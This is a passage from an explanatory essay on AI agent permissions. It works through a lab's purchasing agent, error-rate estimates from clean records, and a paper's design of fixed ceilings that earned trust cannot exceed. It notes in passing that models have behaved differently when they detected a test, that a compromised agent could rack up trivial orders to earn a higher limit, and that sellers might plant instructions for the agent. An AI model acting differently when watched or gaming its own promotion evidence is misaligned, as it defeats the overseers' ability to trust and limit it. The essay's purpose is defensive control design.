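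None of this gives the principal a right to keep the agent running. The blind man is entitled to access his money, and the bank can give him that access by accepting a different agent or providing a person on the telephone.

### A good record as evidence

A good record helps to predict future conduct, which may give a host another reason to treat an old agent better than a new one. This trust differs from a resident's security. Once a resident has lived in an EU country for five years, the government must show that she is a serious threat before it can expel her. A supplier that raises an agent's spending limit after a good year has no comparable duty, and can lower the limit again as soon as its evidence weakens.

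A record can support fairly precise estimates. If an agent has made *n* independent purchases without an error, and the next ones are of the same kind, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below about

3 / *n*.

After 1,000 faultless orders, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. If each order costs £100 and an error wastes the whole amount, the expected loss is at most about 30p per order.

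Suppose the lab now wants the agent to buy £5,000 centrifuges. Even if the error rate stayed the same, the expected loss could be £15 per order. The lab would need 50,000 faultless orders to bring that back to 30p. The error rate may well differ, because choosing a centrifuge requires different judgments from choosing pipette tips. A dishonest seller also has more reason to plant instructions in the description of a centrifuge.

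*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that trust should match an agent's actual abilities and that actions nobody can undo need stricter limits. Sending an email, for example, needs more control than drafting one. The paper also cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they detected a test. A clean record from closely watched orders may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do when nobody is checking.

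The record also loses value when the agent changes. If the lab replaces the model after 1,000 orders and the new one places 50 without an error, those 50 alone show only that its error rate is probably below 6%. The old record still has some value if the tools and spending checks are the same, but the two counts shouldn't simply be added.

### A ceiling that conduct can't raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets out rules for letting an agent earn wider permissions safely. It starts from the problem that an agent can change after its user has assessed it, while the permission is still in force.

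Each permission in the design has three parts. The ceiling, *B*, is the most the agent may ever do under the permission. The active authority, *Pₜ*, is what the agent may do at time *t*. The "transition envelope" lists the changes that can occur without ending the permission.

Suppose the lab manager sets a ceiling of £500 per order of plastic consumables and starts the agent at £100. The agent may learn suppliers' delivery times, but it may not switch to another model or start helper agents. If it switches models, an outside program suspends the permission, even for a £5 box of gloves, because the manager never assessed the agent that would be placing the order.

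While the permission is alive, the system can lower the active limit at any time. It needs evidence to raise it, or to swap one power for a different one. Whatever change somebody proposes, the system keeps only the part that lies under the ceiling:

*Pₜ* = *Pₜ*(proposed) ∩ *B*.

After 200 good orders, the agent's limit might rise from £100 to £300. If the system then proposed £800, the agent would get £500, because only the manager can raise the limit above that, by issuing a new permission.

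Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't take its protected actions beyond the ceiling. They assume that the outside program checks every such action and correctly identifies its possible effects, that the agent can't alter the program, and that helper agents also stay within a ceiling the user set. They don't prove that the actions below the ceiling are what the user wanted.

Shajari's trading system also has a fixed ceiling. Zhang and Zhang mainly add an analysis of evidence that the agent produces itself. If 200 good orders raise the limit, a compromised agent could place 200 orders for single packets of labels and qualify by the afternoon. The manager should therefore assume that an attacker can reach £500, even while the active limit is £100. The lower limit still reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, but it won't reliably stop an attacker.

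To make it one, the manager needs a condition that the agent can't meet by its own actions. She could, for example, require the stockroom to confirm that the goods arrived and fitted the equipment, or require a month to pass between increases. An outside audit or her own signature would also work.

This reasoning counts against schemes that promote agents step by step until they need no supervision. If an agent can produce all the evidence for each promotion, an attacker could make it behave well until it reaches the highest level, so the scheme protects no better than that level does. The evidence may also be about the wrong thing, since an agent can be excellent at comparing prices and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

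An agent's authority also tends to stay high once it has risen, because nothing in the basic rules lowers it. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing a power when the agent hasn't used it for a certain number of steps, or when a new phase of the task begins. This limits accidents, but an agent that earned a power once can usually earn it again in the same way, so the worst case stays the same.

A task can also become more dangerous while the agent stays the same. A coding agent that has tested a program well may next have to publish it to customers, where a mistake would have much greater consequences, even though the agent's model, memory and tools are unchanged. Zhang and Zhang would have the permission cover the phase of the work as well as the tools, so that trust from the easier phase doesn't carry over.

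The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents outgrow their permissions or how often the envelope would suspend a harmless agent. The manager still has to choose the ceiling herself. If she sets it too low, the agent will keep stopping to ask, and if she sets it too high, the proof guarantees very little.

A good record can still help an agent when an alarm goes off. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of the days on which an agent buys badly, and goes off by mistake on one good day in 1,000. If an agent with a long clean record has one bad day in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is correct is about 8%. For an agent that has one bad day in 100, the chance is about 90%. The lab might reasonably check the first agent's orders before stopping it, and stop the second at once. But if the alarm suggests a stolen token, the agent's record matters much less, because a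 thief can steal a reliable agent's token as easily as any other.
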